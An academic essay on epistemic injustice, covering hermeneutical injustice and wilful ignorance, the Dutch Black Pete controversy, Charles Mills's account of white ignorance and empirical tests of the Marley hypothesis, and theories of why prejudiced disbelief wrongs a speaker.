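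Many Black drivers were probably never puzzled, because they could recognise the pattern from talking to one another. They lacked a term that the board would understand. Fricker calls such cases "midway", and takes a British example from Mike and Trevor Phillips's history of post-war Caribbean migration. White Britons discussed whether to accept the newcomers, who already considered themselves British and thought the issue was whether the country would treat them as citizens. Fricker suggests that white Britons did not yet have the concept of someone who was both black and a British citizen.

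But British law already contained the concept. The British Nationality Act 1948 gave the same citizenship to people born in Britain and people born in its colonies. Any white Briton could have learned this, so the problem may not have been a missing concept.

### From gap to refusal

Several philosophers have argued that Fricker's original theory leaves out this possibility. In *Two kinds of unknowing* (2011), Rebecca Mason objects that Fricker described the concepts of dominant groups as if they belonged to everyone. When those concepts have a gap, people on the margins may be unable to make sense of their experience, or they may understand it well while members of the dominant group remain ignorant through their own fault. In the second case, the driver already understands police stops, and the board is at fault for not understanding them.

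Fricker replies that the theory always allowed for this. *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (Goetze 2018) uses diagrams to show that the dispute is partly about what "collective" means. Suppose Black drivers use one set of concepts and the complaints board uses another. José Medina took Fricker's collective stock to be the union of the two sets, which contains every concept that either group has, so "racial profiling" is in the stock as soon as the drivers have it and there is no gap. Fricker says that the stock is the intersection, which contains only the concepts both groups have. A concept that the drivers have and the board lacks is then missing from the stock, and a driver can suffer a hermeneutical injustice without being confused.

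This answers the charge that Fricker's theory leaves such drivers out, but it does not explain why the concept stays out of B. For Fricker, hermeneutical injustice is purely structural and no individual commits it, although a hearer who resists a concept out of self-interest is to blame for resisting. She distinguishes hermeneutical injustice from white ignorance partly because white ignorance does not generally involve a shortage of concepts.

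Gaile Pohlhaus's *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012) introduces the term wilful hermeneutical ignorance for cases where members of a dominant group refuse to learn concepts that people on the margins have developed. Landström (2022) sets out the reasoning in *On hermeneutical openness and wilful hermeneutical ignorance*. People on the margins have to understand the concerns of those with power over them, but powerful people can usually manage without understanding the margins. A concept such as "white privilege" also draws attention to things a white person may never have had reason to notice. That person can then dismiss the concept as describing nothing, although they would have to learn to use it to find out whether it does.

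On this account, the board members are at fault if they dismiss "racial profiling" as a slogan before finding out what it means. Their position makes this mistake easy to make, but they can avoid it because people can learn concepts they would never have picked up from their own experience. Pohlhaus thinks this takes practice, including making mistakes and accepting correction from people who use the concept well.

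In *A Cautionary Tale* (2012), Kristie Dotson calls the resulting harm to the speaker contributory injustice. It occurs when a hearer's wilful ignorance prevents someone from adding to what a community knows. The driver understands the stops and has words for them that other Black drivers recognise, but the board insists on judging his complaint with its own inadequate concepts. On Dotson's account, the fault is therefore both structural, because the board's concepts are inadequate, and personal, because its members refuse to use better ones.

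The remedy depends on whether the cause is exclusion or refusal. Bringing more Black people into law, journalism and police oversight should help close a gap caused by exclusion, but it might expose a refusal without ending it. Clanchy points out that a group could hold prominent positions in all these professions while some people still deliberately refuse its concepts.

Concepts can also fail to spread when nobody refuses them. Davis (2018) observes in *On Epistemic Appropriation* that concepts first develop within communities, and that segregation can stop them from spreading further. A white official who has never heard Black drivers discuss police stops has not yet refused any of the concepts they use. Groups also sometimes have reason to keep a concept to themselves. Fricker quotes the writer Alice Walker, whose parents taught their children in the segregated South to regard white people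 as "stunted" and their conduct as something like the weather. Sharing this view with white neighbours could have been dangerous. So a concept's absence from general use does not by itself show that anyone refused it.

### The dispute over Black Pete

A Dutch controversy shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. In early December, Dutch children receive presents from Saint Nicholas, an old white man in a red cloak. His traditional servant, Black Pete, is a clownish figure who speaks broken Dutch. White performers play him in blackface, with red lips, an afro wig and gold earrings. In early 2013, United Nations human rights experts wrote to the Dutch government about complaints that the character perpetuates a degrading stereotype of people of African descent. The government replied that it knew some people considered him offensive, but that it saw the occasion as a traditional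 children's festival.

*Multicultural Literacy, Epistemic Injustice, and White Ignorance* (Catala, 2019) reports that most white citizens agreed with the government, while people who called Black Pete racist met with disbelief, insults, threats and even violence. Many Dutch towns have since replaced the blackface with smudges of soot. The dispute is still a useful test because both sides thought that racism was wrong and that Black Pete would be wrong if he were racist.

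Any Dutch speaker could understand the critics' slogan, "Black Pete is racism", but Catala argues that the two sides meant different things by "racism". Most white citizens took it to be explicit personal prejudice, such as the belief that Black people are inferior. The critics' complaint makes better sense if racism can also be structural, which means that institutions and customs together disadvantage a group even if nobody involved dislikes its members.

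Catala illustrates structural racism with a story from the American civil rights leader Whitney Young. An employer says he would hire Black workers if they were educated. The schools say they could educate Black children better if the families lived in good neighbourhoods. The builder says he would sell the families houses if they had the money, which sends Young back to the employer. Each answer may be sincere, but together they keep Black people out of jobs, good schools and good neighbourhoods. Catala counts blackface among the customs that contribute to such a structure.

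Many white citizens lacked, or declined to use, the concept of structural racism. This would explain why some of them seemed sincerely puzzled. Someone who thinks racism means ill will, and who feels only affection for a figure from childhood, will hear criticism of that figure as a false accusation of hatred. Catala thinks the Dutch image of themselves as a tolerant people made this worse, because people reasoned that since they were tolerant, nothing they did could be racist. Catala replies that this reasoning is backwards, since a people is tolerant only to the extent that its practices are.

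Catala classifies the whole dispute as a hermeneutical injustice, and argues that it overlaps with white ignorance. Catala sees a gap in mainstream concepts even when a marginalised group has the right concept and others block or ignore it, so the classification covers both missing and refused concepts. Distinguishing the two matters when judging the people involved. A parent who had only ever heard racism described as hatred did lack the concept. The government is harder to excuse, because the experts had explained their concern about stereotypes and second-class citizenship in writing, and it responded by changing the subject to presents. That looks like a refusal, and if so, the Black citizens behind the complaint suffered a contributory injustice.

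Some defenders may have understood the charge and pretended not to. Clanchy discusses the similar case of a benefits official who pretends not to understand in order to turn down a claim, and treats it as a separate wrong because the claimant's difficulty does not come from a lack of suitable concepts. Catala's evidence cannot show how common each attitude was, because it consists mainly of the government's answer and news reports, which do not record how many defenders had ever heard the structural account explained.

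### When declining a concept is disagreement

A defender of Black Pete could object that this argument treats disagreement as a defect. There are respectable reasons to resist a broad concept of racism. If the word covers both a violent bigot and a parent in face paint, it may lose some of its power to condemn the bigot. And if everyone who rejected a marginalised group's concept were guilty of wilful ignorance, nobody could legitimately criticise such a concept, including members of the group, who often disagree among themselves about which concepts best describe their lives.

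The objection is right that declining a concept is not wrong in itself. Landström argues that openness to other people's concepts requires taking them seriously as possible corrections to one's own view, but does not require agreement. Goetze similarly holds that hearers should understand a dissenting interpretation before criticising it, but need not accept every one they meet.

This suggests some ways to tell disagreement from refusal by what people do. Someone who disagrees can explain the concept in terms its users would accept and say roughly which new cases it would cover. Their reasons concern the concept or its application to the case. They can also say what evidence would change their mind, and they respond when someone produces it.

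The appeal to tradition fails this test. The critics never denied that Black Pete was traditional, and a custom can be both traditional and racist. (Catala dates the character to the mid-nineteenth century, when the Netherlands still had slavery in its colonies.) The appeal to children's enjoyment fails for the same reason. The claim that Pete is black only because he climbs down chimneys is a better attempt, since a sooty servant need not be a caricature of an African. But soot does not explain the lips, the wig or the earrings. Someone who hears this objection and keeps repeating the chimney story without answering it is no longer just disagreeing.

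By contrast, someone might accept that racism can be structural but doubt that a yearly festival affects who gets a job or a house. This person understands the concept but disputes whether it applies. The doubt is reasonable, because Catala proposes that blackface contributes to unequal opportunities but does not measure the effect. Critics of blackface could reply with evidence of such an effect, or argue that a degrading caricature wrongs people whatever it does to their job prospects. Either way, the two sides would be having the argument that the government avoided in its answer.

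People cannot reliably apply the test by looking inward, because those who refuse a concept may sincerely believe that they have considered it. *Wilful hermeneutical ignorance to the (qualified) rescue of knowledge-first* (2024) argues that a wilfully ignorant belief must be unjustified at least partly because of factors outside the believer's awareness. To judge blame, Fricker asks how far the hearer could reasonably have been expected to notice the shortage of concepts. A complaints board in 1975 might have had some excuse for not knowing what "racial profiling" meant, but a board that has received fifty complaints using the term has very little.

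Nobody has time to master every concept that others find useful, so it seems fair to expect more of people whose decisions depend on understanding someone. Clanchy proposes reducing that dependence. Wood needed the official to understand her only because the benefit rules excluded anyone who had left a job voluntarily. With a generous basic income, she would not have had to explain herself to him. Similarly, if the police had to compare their stops each year with the drivers on the road and correct any bias they found, the driver's chance of redress would not depend on the board's willingness to learn a new concept.

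## White ignorance: how a society fails to know about race

A police complaints board could understand what racial profiling is and still not know whether officers practise it, because nobody has compared the race of the drivers they stop with the race of drivers on the road. The board's members might be fair-minded people who would have believed the figures if anyone had collected them. Charles Mills's term "white ignorance" covers many failures of this kind. He defined it in a 2007 essay, reprinted in *Black Rights/White Wrongs* (2017).

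### What makes ignorance white

Mills uses "ignorance" to cover both false belief and the absence of true belief. A person might believe that Black Americans had the same opportunities as everyone else once slavery ended, or might never have heard of redlining, a form of racial discrimination in lending. Such ignorance counts as white only if white racism or white racial domination plays "a crucial causal role" in it. Hardly any white people know the temperature twenty miles underground, but this isn't white ignorance, because race has nothing to do with it. Mills holds that people began to classify one another as white only in the modern period, so on his account nobody in ancient Greece could have had white ignorance.

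White ignorance can result from a person's own prejudice or from social structure. Mills gives the example of an unprejudiced person who believes a falsehood about opportunity after slavery because society has suppressed the facts that would correct it. He thought such cases matter most now that the law no longer openly supports racial domination. He also included moral ignorance, meaning mistaken judgements about right and wrong.

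"White" therefore describes the cause of the ignorance, and people of any race can have it. A Black pupil who learns from the same misleading textbook as her white classmates may share their mistake. But Mills does not extend the term to every error that racism has influenced. Early Black Muslim theology taught that an evil Black scientist had created white people as devils. Mills thinks this doctrine, which reverses white racist theories, belongs in a separate category.

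Mills describes white ignorance as a tendency that people can overcome. Class, gender, nationality and religion all affect what a white person is likely to believe, and some white people learn what their neighbours get wrong. McGoey (2024), in *Hierarchies of White Advantage and Reciprist Epistemology*, criticises the concept for treating white consciousness as monolithic and calls for more attention to what very poor people of different races have in common. Mills had already answered the first point by saying that sociologists routinely generalise about groups and need only do so cautiously. The second point is harder to answer, because the concept can draw attention away from class even if it allows for differences among white people.

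The causal test can be difficult to apply. Mills imagines a scientific truth, P, that researchers would easily have discovered if widespread racism had not prevented it. Further research on P would have led them to Q, and Q to R. Mills leaves open whether everyone's ignorance of R is also white ignorance, and says that borderline cases do not undermine the central ones. That is fair, but even a central case involves a claim about what people would have known if history had gone differently, which is rarely easy to prove.

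### Five components

Mills divides coming to know something into perception, conception, memory, testimony and group interest, and argues that race can distort each of them.

People perceive the world through inherited ideas, so they can miss what is in front of them. English colonists in North America survived because of Native American farming, yet a myth grew up that Native Americans were a nation of hunters. The settlers also saw the land as untouched wilderness, although people had been reshaping it for thousands of years.

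Conception concerns the ideas people use to think about others. The Declaration of Independence states that all men are equal and later refers to "merciless Indian Savages". Mills argues that neither Thomas Jefferson nor his readers would have noticed a contradiction, because they did not regard a savage as fully a man. The word also implied that Native Americans had no real government. A colonist who thought of them as savages would have struggled to learn how they governed themselves, even if he bore them no ill will.

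Mills illustrates the role of memory with the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, where ten million people died, according to the writer Adam Hochschild. Officials in Brussels burned state archives for eight days, and the city's Africa museum did not mention the deaths. In the 1970s, a Belgian ambassador in West Africa was astonished to read about them in a Liberian newspaper and took the report for slander. He then learned that the international press had campaigned about the killings from 1900 to 1910.

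White violence could also keep testimony from reaching white people. In 1921 a race riot in Tulsa, Oklahoma, killed perhaps 300 people. When a white researcher, Ed Wheeler, looked for evidence in 1970, the official records had vanished. Black survivors let him use their photographs only if he promised not to reveal their names, because they still feared retribution after almost fifty years. Their caution resembles the smothering that Dotson describes, except that they feared violence more than misunderstanding.

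Finally, white people often had an interest in not knowing. Settlers who farmed land taken from Native Americans had good reason to prefer the story that it had been empty. Psychologists have long studied how individuals reason towards conclusions that suit them, and Mills extends the idea to racial groups. The extension needs support, because a group has no mind of its own and can't deceive itself as a person can. Mills cites research by the political scientists Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders, who found that white Americans' opinions on racial policy depended more on perceived threats to white people collectively than on threats to their own welfare.

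The five components reinforce one another. Because survivors in Tulsa kept quiet, a white resident in 1970 might never have heard of the riot and might assume that the city's Black and white families had started with the same chances. That assumption leads the resident to see Black poverty as a sign of unwillingness to work. A Black neighbour who blames the past then seems to be making excuses, and after a few conversations the neighbour stops bringing it up. The resident is comfortable with this view and has little reason to check it.

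### People, reasoning or institutions

Philosophers disagree about which part of this process makes someone's ignorance white ignorance. On an agential view, the ignorant person actively maintains their own ignorance. Bain (2023) explains in *Mills's account of white ignorance* that Nadja El Kassar interpreted Mills this way in 2018. On her reading, people stay ignorant by avoiding evidence, holding on to false beliefs and not listening to others.

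In *What is White Ignorance?* (2020), Annette Martín discusses a similar view, that white people protect both their material advantages and their sense of being good people in a mostly just world. This would explain why evidence so often fails to change their minds. The view explains less well why so many people make the *same* mistake. Someone who wants to feel comfortable about racial inequality could choose among many false beliefs, so Martín asks why the common stereotype is that Black women are angry rather than, for instance, timid. A motive for ignorance also doesn't show that a person has chosen it. Freedman (2024), in *Knowing Better*, argues that philosophers are wrong to use "motivated ignorance" and "willful ignorance" interchangeably.

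Martín reads Mills as a cognitivist, someone who holds that white ignorance comes from faulty reasoning and that social practices explain the faults. For example, people can learn false premises from their society, or learn to distrust good witnesses. People who absorb the same premises tend to make the same mistakes.

But Martín thinks this is still too narrow, and gives the example of Rebecca, who believes that America has always welcomed people of every race. She doesn't know that racial restrictions on becoming a citizen lasted until 1952, or that the law that ended them allowed only about 2,000 immigrants a year from a large part of Asia. (Martín says that no non-white resident could become a citizen before 1952, but Congress had opened naturalisation to people of African descent in 1870.) Rebecca's school taught her the patriotic story and left out institutional racism. The story gave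 her a false premise, but the omission only kept facts from her, and she could reason perfectly from what remained and never learn of the law.

Martín therefore proposes a structuralist definition. A person's ignorance of a fact is white ignorance if and only if it results at least partly from a social process that meets two conditions:

1. The process systematically helps to produce white racial domination.
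2. It does so at least partly by promoting ignorance of that fact.

Suppose a doctor misses an article about a new treatment for sickle cell disease because unfair expectations of women have left her with too much administrative work. Her Black patients suffer, but this is not white ignorance, because those expectations do not systematically produce racial injustice. It would be white ignorance if she had skipped the article because her profession gives low priority to patients of colour. The definition also covers a doctor who has neither avoided the truth nor reasoned badly, but who cannot tell whether a drug will suit an Indigenous Latina patient because 96% of the participants in the relevant kind of genetic study were of European descent.

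Bain agrees that a good account must be structural but replies that Mills's account already was. Mills wrote about textbooks that play down wars against Native Americans, and about Belgian schoolchildren who never learn what happened in the Congo. Bain also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate practices that withhold information from practices that distort reasoning. In Operation Legacy, British officials burned, sank or hid colonial files that recorded violence. This removed evidence, but it also encouraged the false premise that the empire had committed no atrocities and made survivors who described them seem less credible.

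Bain has the better reading of Mills, who explicitly allowed for impersonal structural causes. Mills's later chapter *Global white ignorance* (2015) says that white ignorance is not best modelled as a collection of individual white people's mistaken beliefs. But Mills also called it a cognitive tendency, and Rebecca need not have any tendency except to believe her teachers, so Martín's definition fits her case more exactly. Martín concedes that this definition gives less detail about how people become ignorant and makes it harder to say who is to blame.

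The choice also affects which remedies might work. A better syllabus could correct Rebecca's ignorance, but it would do little for an adult who has read the history and refuses to think about it.

### Ignorance without missing concepts

Rebecca already has the concepts of race, citizenship and law, and could understand the 1952 act if someone told her about it. This is one reason Fricker separates most white ignorance from hermeneutical injustice. Fricker's example comes from Mike and Trevor Phillips, who were shocked to realise that British films about the Second World War had left out African and Caribbean servicemen entirely. White audiences could easily have understood a film about a Jamaican airman, but they did not know that such people had served.

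Her other reason is that white ignorance normally involves a culpable resistance to uncomfortable facts, whereas hermeneutical injustice need not be any hearer's fault. The two overlap when a white community has an interest in refusing to adopt a concept that Black people already use.

Fricker's point about concepts works well for the war films but less well for "savage". The colonists had a concept, but it was a bad one that made true information hard to take in, so they were not merely uninformed. Her claim about blame is also hard to reconcile with Mills, whose central modern case is a person without prejudice whom society has misinformed. Fricker replies that such a person should usually have noticed that something was missing. That might be true of a historian, but a child at the cinema in 1955 could not be expected to notice.

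### How information about racism gets stuck

A fact may fail to spread even if nobody censors it. Bayruns García analyses this using two norms from the philosopher John Greco. The first is that members of a community should question what outsiders tell them, which keeps falsehoods out. The second is that once information is inside the community, members should generally accept it from one another, so that it reaches everyone who needs it.

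Suppose Marisol and Chad belong to a group of business graduates who help each other find work. Marisol, who is Afro-Latina, tells Chad, who is white, that employers rejected her because they wrongly assumed she lacked analytical skills. She is right, but Chad's prejudice leads him to treat her as he would an outsider. He doesn't believe her, so he tells no one else. Her report also threatens his belief that he deserves what he has, since it implies that he may have benefited from an unfair advantage.

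The effect is worse for information that few members are likely to have. If Marisol hears that a bank is hiring and Chad ignores her, another member will probably hear the same news and pass it on. But only one other member is Afro-Latina, so few others are likely to learn from experience how employers treat Afro-Latina applicants. The rest of the group is also least likely to believe the members who are most likely to know about the discrimination.

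Bayruns García stipulates that Marisol is right, but in real life rejected applicants seldom learn an employer's reasons, and a friend who asks how they know may simply be careful. To show that prejudice obstructs the flow of information, a researcher would need to find that members question Marisol more than they question white colleagues who make equally uncertain claims.

Racism might also affect how confident people should be in their true beliefs. In *Charles Mills’ Epistemology and Its Importance for Social Science and Social Theory*, Bayruns García (2024) argues that Mills's view covers this effect too, and applies the view to academic research. If scholars have ignored their Black critics, as Mills says American social scientists did for decades, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

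### Testing the Marley hypothesis

The theory predicts that people who know less about past racism will see less racism today. Psychologists call a version of this the Marley hypothesis, after a Bob Marley lyric about knowing your history. It holds that white Americans perceive less racism than Black Americans partly because they know less about its history.

Nelson, Adams and Salter first tested this in *The Marley Hypothesis* (2013). They gave 199 white and 74 Black students a list of statements about racist events in American history, some real and some plausibly invented, and asked which were true. The invented events were necessary because a student who believed every allegation of racism would identify all the real events without knowing any history. Accepting nine out of ten real events is evidence of knowledge only if the student accepts fewer of the invented ones, such as three out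 of ten.

Black students correctly accepted more of the real events without accepting more of the false ones. They also perceived more racism in the present, and the difference in historical knowledge statistically accounted for part of that gap. White students who considered their racial identity more important perceived less racism, while Black students who did so perceived more, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance*. In the University of Kansas' *Researcher correlates awareness of racism to knowledge of U.S. history* (2013), Adams suggests that the usual accounts of American history developed to promote a positive national identity at the expense of facing up to racism. This would link Mills's components of memory and group interest.

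A weakness of the study is that the white students attended a midwestern university and the Black students two historically Black universities, so the groups may have had very different history lessons. In *Ignoring history, denying racism* (2019), Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues addressed this by comparing Black and white students at a single, racially diverse university. They again found that white students knew less about past racism, and that this helped explain why they were more likely to deny systemic racism.

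But in *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism*, Strickhouser, Zell and Harris reported two replications in another region, neither of which showed a significant racial difference in knowledge. The gap was much smaller than in the earlier work, so it could not explain why the two groups perceived racism differently.

Political differences may partly explain why these results conflict. *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022) surveyed 463 white Americans, who judged 16 statements about Black history as true or false. Republicans knew less about historical racism than Democrats and perceived less racism today. Ethan Zell, one of the researchers, suggests in PsyPost's *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism* that earlier results may have varied because some white samples were more conservative than others.

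These comparisons don't show that learning history changes what people perceive, since people who already worry about racism may read more about its history. Experiments are better evidence. Bonam and colleagues taught some participants about the racist history of American housing policy, and those participants then acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group.

In the most recent experiment, reported in *Perceptions of racism in voter suppression*, Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam (2025) taught some of their 243 participants about past racism in voting laws. The lesson worked best for people, Black or white, who did not identify strongly with their race. Among white participants who identified strongly with theirs, it reduced perceptions of racism. If white ignorance were only a shortage of facts, teaching the facts should not have had this effect. The result fits Mills's claim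 that group interest shapes what people accept, but it concerns a subgroup of a fairly small sample and needs to be replicated.

A further limit of all these studies is that the researchers could mark answers about history as right or wrong but had no such standard for perceptions of racism today. Their results can show that people who know more history tend to perceive more racism, and that historical knowledge sometimes leads people to perceive more of it, but not that those perceptions are correct.

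### Whether the ignorance is about race

Economic statistics can be used to check people's beliefs about racial inequality. Martín cites research by Kraus, Rucker and Richeson (2017), who asked Americans to estimate how much Black families earn and own for every $100 that white families do. The average answer was about $85 for both. The true figures were $57.30 for income and $5 for wealth.

A sceptic could reply that people are bad at estimating most social statistics. Mills himself says that people don't know the exact distribution of income in the United States for reasons unrelated to race. Black respondents in the research also overestimated how equal the races were. If the same people guessed that tenants own $85 for every $100 that homeowners own, when the true figure was about as low as the racial one, their mistake about race would look like part of a general failure to grasp how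 unequal wealth is. To show that race matters, researchers would have to find a larger error for racial gaps than for other gaps of the same size, or trace the error to something like segregated schooling.

The general explanation is less convincing for beliefs about unfair treatment. Martín cites surveys in which 38% of white Americans and 74% of Black Americans said Black people are treated less fairly when applying for a loan. For medical treatment, the figures were 26% and 59%. A general weakness with statistics would not produce such large differences between the races. Black respondents may know more because they or their relatives have experienced discrimination. But if white people miss this evidence because they live and work apart from Black people, racial segregation has helped cause their ignorance, as Mills's structural account requires.

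The difference between white Republicans and white Democrats shows that race is not the only influence. This does not refute Mills, who expected white people to differ.

### Whether the theory explains away disagreement

A more serious worry is that no one's dissent seems able to count as evidence against the theory. If a white person denies that some practice is racist, a believer in the theory can call this white ignorance. If a Black person agrees with the denial, the believer can say that people of any race may have white ignorance.

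Mills was a realist who thought there were facts about race to get right, and he used the word "ignorance" because it implies the possibility of knowledge. A critic who accuses someone of white ignorance must therefore show that the person has missed a truth, using evidence that does not depend on the person's race or motives, and then show that racism or racial domination helped cause the mistake. Proving the cause is not enough, because people can believe something true for self-serving reasons.

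Supporters of the theory do not always first show that the claim people are said to be ignorant of is true. Bayruns García notes that 69% of white Americans in one poll believed that Black and white people had equal opportunity in the job market, and treats this as a sign that information is not reaching them. Researchers can test that belief, for instance by sending employers identical applications under different names. But Bayruns García also treats as information the claim that the United States has not done enough to remedy racial injustice, which about 60% of white Americans rejected in 2020. Whether it has done enough depends on what a country owes and to whom, and people who know the same history can disagree about that. Mills thought that people could be ignorant of moral truths too, but a poll cannot establish a moral truth, so a critic would have to argue for it.

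Critical race theory is a body of legal scholarship, though many Americans now use the name for any teaching about structural racism. Dolan (2025), in *Lack of racial knowledge predicts opposition to critical race theory*, describes four studies of American college students in which those who knew less about race were more likely to oppose critical race theory. Some of them might change their minds if they learned more. But ignorance may not explain all opposition, since a parent could know the history well and still think such lessons are unsuitable for eight-year-olds.

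## What kind of wrong it is, who answers for it, and what it does to moral knowledge

Calling disbelief or ignorance unjust is a moral criticism, so it needs an explanation of what the wrong is and who is to blame for it. Being disbelieved can lose people a court case or delay their medical treatment, but such consequences can't fully explain the wrong because they depend partly on luck. The police would have wronged Duwayne Brooks even if they had caught every attacker.

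### A speaker who loses nothing

The philosopher Jeremy Wanderer imagines a swimmer who ignores a lifeguard's shark warning out of prejudice and dies as a result. Suppose the lifeguard is Black, the swimmer is white and the prejudice is racial, and the lifeguard suffers no reprimand or loss of confidence. The lifeguard then suffers none of what Fricker calls secondary harms, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides into practical ones, such as a lost promotion, and epistemic ones, such as losing trust in one's own judgement. If the swimmer still wronged the lifeguard, something other than these harms must explain why.

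Fricker's explanation relies on a distinction between informants and sources of information. An informant tells people things and can give reasons for them. A guest who arrives wet and shaking an umbrella is a source of information, because the host can work out that it is raining, much as someone can learn from a felled tree by counting its rings. Using someone as a source is usually harmless, but Fricker thinks a prejudiced hearer reduces the speaker to a *mere* source and so treats a person as an object.

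This would explain how the swimmer could wrong the lifeguard without harming the lifeguard, but it doesn't quite describe what the swimmer did. He might have asked the same lifeguard for the time and believed the answer. Fricker herself notes that the most racist citizens of Maycomb would have trusted Tom Robinson on many everyday matters. The jurors also thought that Robinson was lying about what had happened at the Ewells' house, so they must have thought he knew what had happened and could choose to deceive them, which a mere object can't do.

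Aidan McGlynn widens Fricker's idea using Martha Nussbaum's list of seven ways to treat a person as a thing. One is to treat people as interchangeable, which fits Davis's case of the professor who asks a student to speak for all Black people. Another is to use them as tools. Crawford (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, replies that hearers often do both innocently. A lawyer considering a class action may treat one affected person's account as being as good as another's. A traveller who overhears a passenger describing the weather at their destination may care only about whether to book a taxi.

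Gaile Pohlhaus proposed in 2014 that the hearer treats the speaker as a lesser version of the hearer, accepting what the speaker knows only when it fits the hearer's own experience. This describes the police complaints board well, since the board might believe a Black driver about a worn tyre but not about a pattern of stops. It describes the swimmer poorly, because being white leaves no gap in his experience of sharks, and he would have believed a white lifeguard who said the same thing.

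Crawford also doubts that being closed-minded toward someone is enough to wrong them, and cites Ishani Maitra's example of Zara, who dismisses a newspaper article because its author supports the Tea Party, a conservative American movement. Zara may be narrow-minded, but she doesn't seem to have wronged the author, since people do not generally owe one another a hearing on everything.

Other philosophers understand the wrong as a failure of recognition. Many draw on the German theorist Axel Honneth, who argues that people need recognition from others to develop self-confidence, self-respect and self-esteem. Fricker (2018), in *Epistemic Injustice and Recognition Theory*, welcomes this approach and suggests that someone who is repeatedly disbelieved may lose respect for themselves as a knower even while seeing that the judgement is mistaken, although a supportive community can help them resist.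 But if the wrong were damage to how a person regards themselves, the swimmer would have done nothing wrong, because the lifeguard has resisted that damage.

So a recognition account needs to say that the swimmer denied the lifeguard a status, regardless of how the lifeguard felt. *Moral Wrongs, Epistemic Wrongs* (2025) takes this kind of view and describes epistemic injustice as "a global failure of recognition" that attacks a person's normative standing, or what others owe them. "Global" cannot mean that the hearer distrusts the speaker on every subject, because the swimmer would then be a counterexample.

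In *Understanding Social Struggles*, the introduction to a 2026 collection, Hänel and Schuppert ask whether epistemic injustice causes failures of recognition, results from them or is itself one. Only the last possibility helps with the lifeguard, because causes and effects can be absent in a particular case. They also report a doubt from Mari Mikkola, who uses Mills's racial contract to argue that people can recognise those they exclude. For example, several American slave states banned teaching enslaved people to read, which would have been pointless if lawmakers had believed them incapable of learning. People can therefore recognise a capacity without respecting it.

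Crawford gives a fuller account of what respect requires by adapting T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if others could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. The lifeguard can object to a principle that lets hearers discount speakers because of their race. If people generally followed it, Black people could not take a full part in exchanging reasons, which everyone needs to do to test their beliefs and form a stable sense of who they are. The swimmer can object that a principle forbidding such discounting would require effort to overcome a habit, but his objection is much weaker, so he cannot justify his response to the lifeguard.

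Because the lifeguard objects to the principle, the objection holds even on a day when the disbelief does the lifeguard no harm. A critic could say that Crawford is relying on harms from other days to explain the wrong. But breaking a promise can likewise wrong the person who received it, even if they turn out not to need what was promised.

David Coady treats credibility as a good that society can distribute unfairly. On this view, the lifeguard received less than a fair share. But so did the ethicist in Fricker's example, whom a colleague innocently mistook for a medic, so an unfair share does not by itself explain why the swimmer's disbelief was insulting. The distributive view is more useful for patterns in which one race is believed much less than another, even though each of the thousands of hearers may be blameless.

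Crawford's account therefore seems best for a single encounter and Coady's for a whole society. A person can be wronged in one encounter without facing the same prejudice across society. Dunne and Kotsonis (2024), in *Carving at the Joints*, describe a patient who dismisses a surgeon's advice because she thinks that white, heterosexual, middle-aged men should never be trusted. They argue that she wrongs him as a knower without harming him, since no widespread prejudice undermines his credibility elsewhere. The Black lifeguard may not be harmed on the beach either, but is far more likely to meet the same prejudice again at a bank or a police station.

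### When ignorance excuses

A hearer can wrong a speaker without being to blame. Fricker's example is Herbert Greenleaf in *The Talented Mr Ripley*, set in the 1950s, who dismisses Marge Sherwood's correct suspicions about his son's disappearance as "female intuition". Fricker thinks he does Sherwood an injustice but is not to blame, because men like him in that society did not yet have the concepts to criticise their own prejudice. She allows Sherwood only a "resentment of disappointment", because Greenleaf could have done better only by being exceptional. The jurors in Maycomb have less excuse by this standard, since Finch had just named their prejudice to them.

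Michele Moody-Adams argued in *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994) that people are too quick to excuse others because of their culture. Much of what looks like inability is "affected ignorance", or choosing not to know what one can and should know. American slaveholders, for example, advertised in newspapers for people who had run away, so they had clear evidence that the people they enslaved did not accept their condition. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright attributed such escapes to a disease he named drapetomania. His readers already had the evidence and a concept of freedom, but he offered them a new concept that let them ignore the evidence.

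The excuse works better when nobody yet knows whether a complaint is justified. In *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”*, Christman (2012) gives the example of people who feel so estranged from a healthy limb that they ask surgeons to remove it, and who say doctors do not properly hear them. They may have a genuine interest that medicine lacks the words for, or an idiosyncratic wish that nobody is obliged to satisfy. Until that becomes clearer, a doctor who tries to be sensitive to misunderstood patients cannot tell what that requires.

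Fricker's allowance is reasonable where people would have needed a new concept to see that anything was wrong. It is a poor excuse for slavery, because nobody needs a new concept to see that a person is in pain. Many cases are harder because people seldom choose ignorance all at once. An official can remain ignorant of discrimination in the department by deciding not to open a particular letter, then deciding not to order a survey, each time for some innocent reason. Any blame has to be for these smaller choices, and a critic needs to show what the official had reason to suspect when making them.

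Someone who is not to blame may still have a responsibility to act. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished blame for the past from people's shared responsibility to change the structures they take part in. A teacher who innocently taught a false history of Reconstruction need not feel guilty, but should correct the lesson after learning the truth.

### Better listeners and better institutions

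Fricker's main remedy is a virtue she calls testimonial justice. A hearer who has it notices when prejudice may be lowering the credibility they give a speaker, and raises it to compensate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, hearers can do this by reflecting on their judgements, or their prejudice may fade as they get to know someone. Fricker accepts that people will only ever have the virtue in part.

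*There's No Justice* (2016) argues that pursuing a virtue is not the solution to epistemic injustice. One difficulty is that prejudiced judgements feel accurate to the people who make them. The detective in the earlier example should be 75% confident in a witness but is only 65% confident because of prejudice. To correct this, he would have to know that he is ten points too low, and if he knew that, he would already have an unprejudiced view of the evidence. If he guesses and adds twenty points, he will be too confident in the witness.

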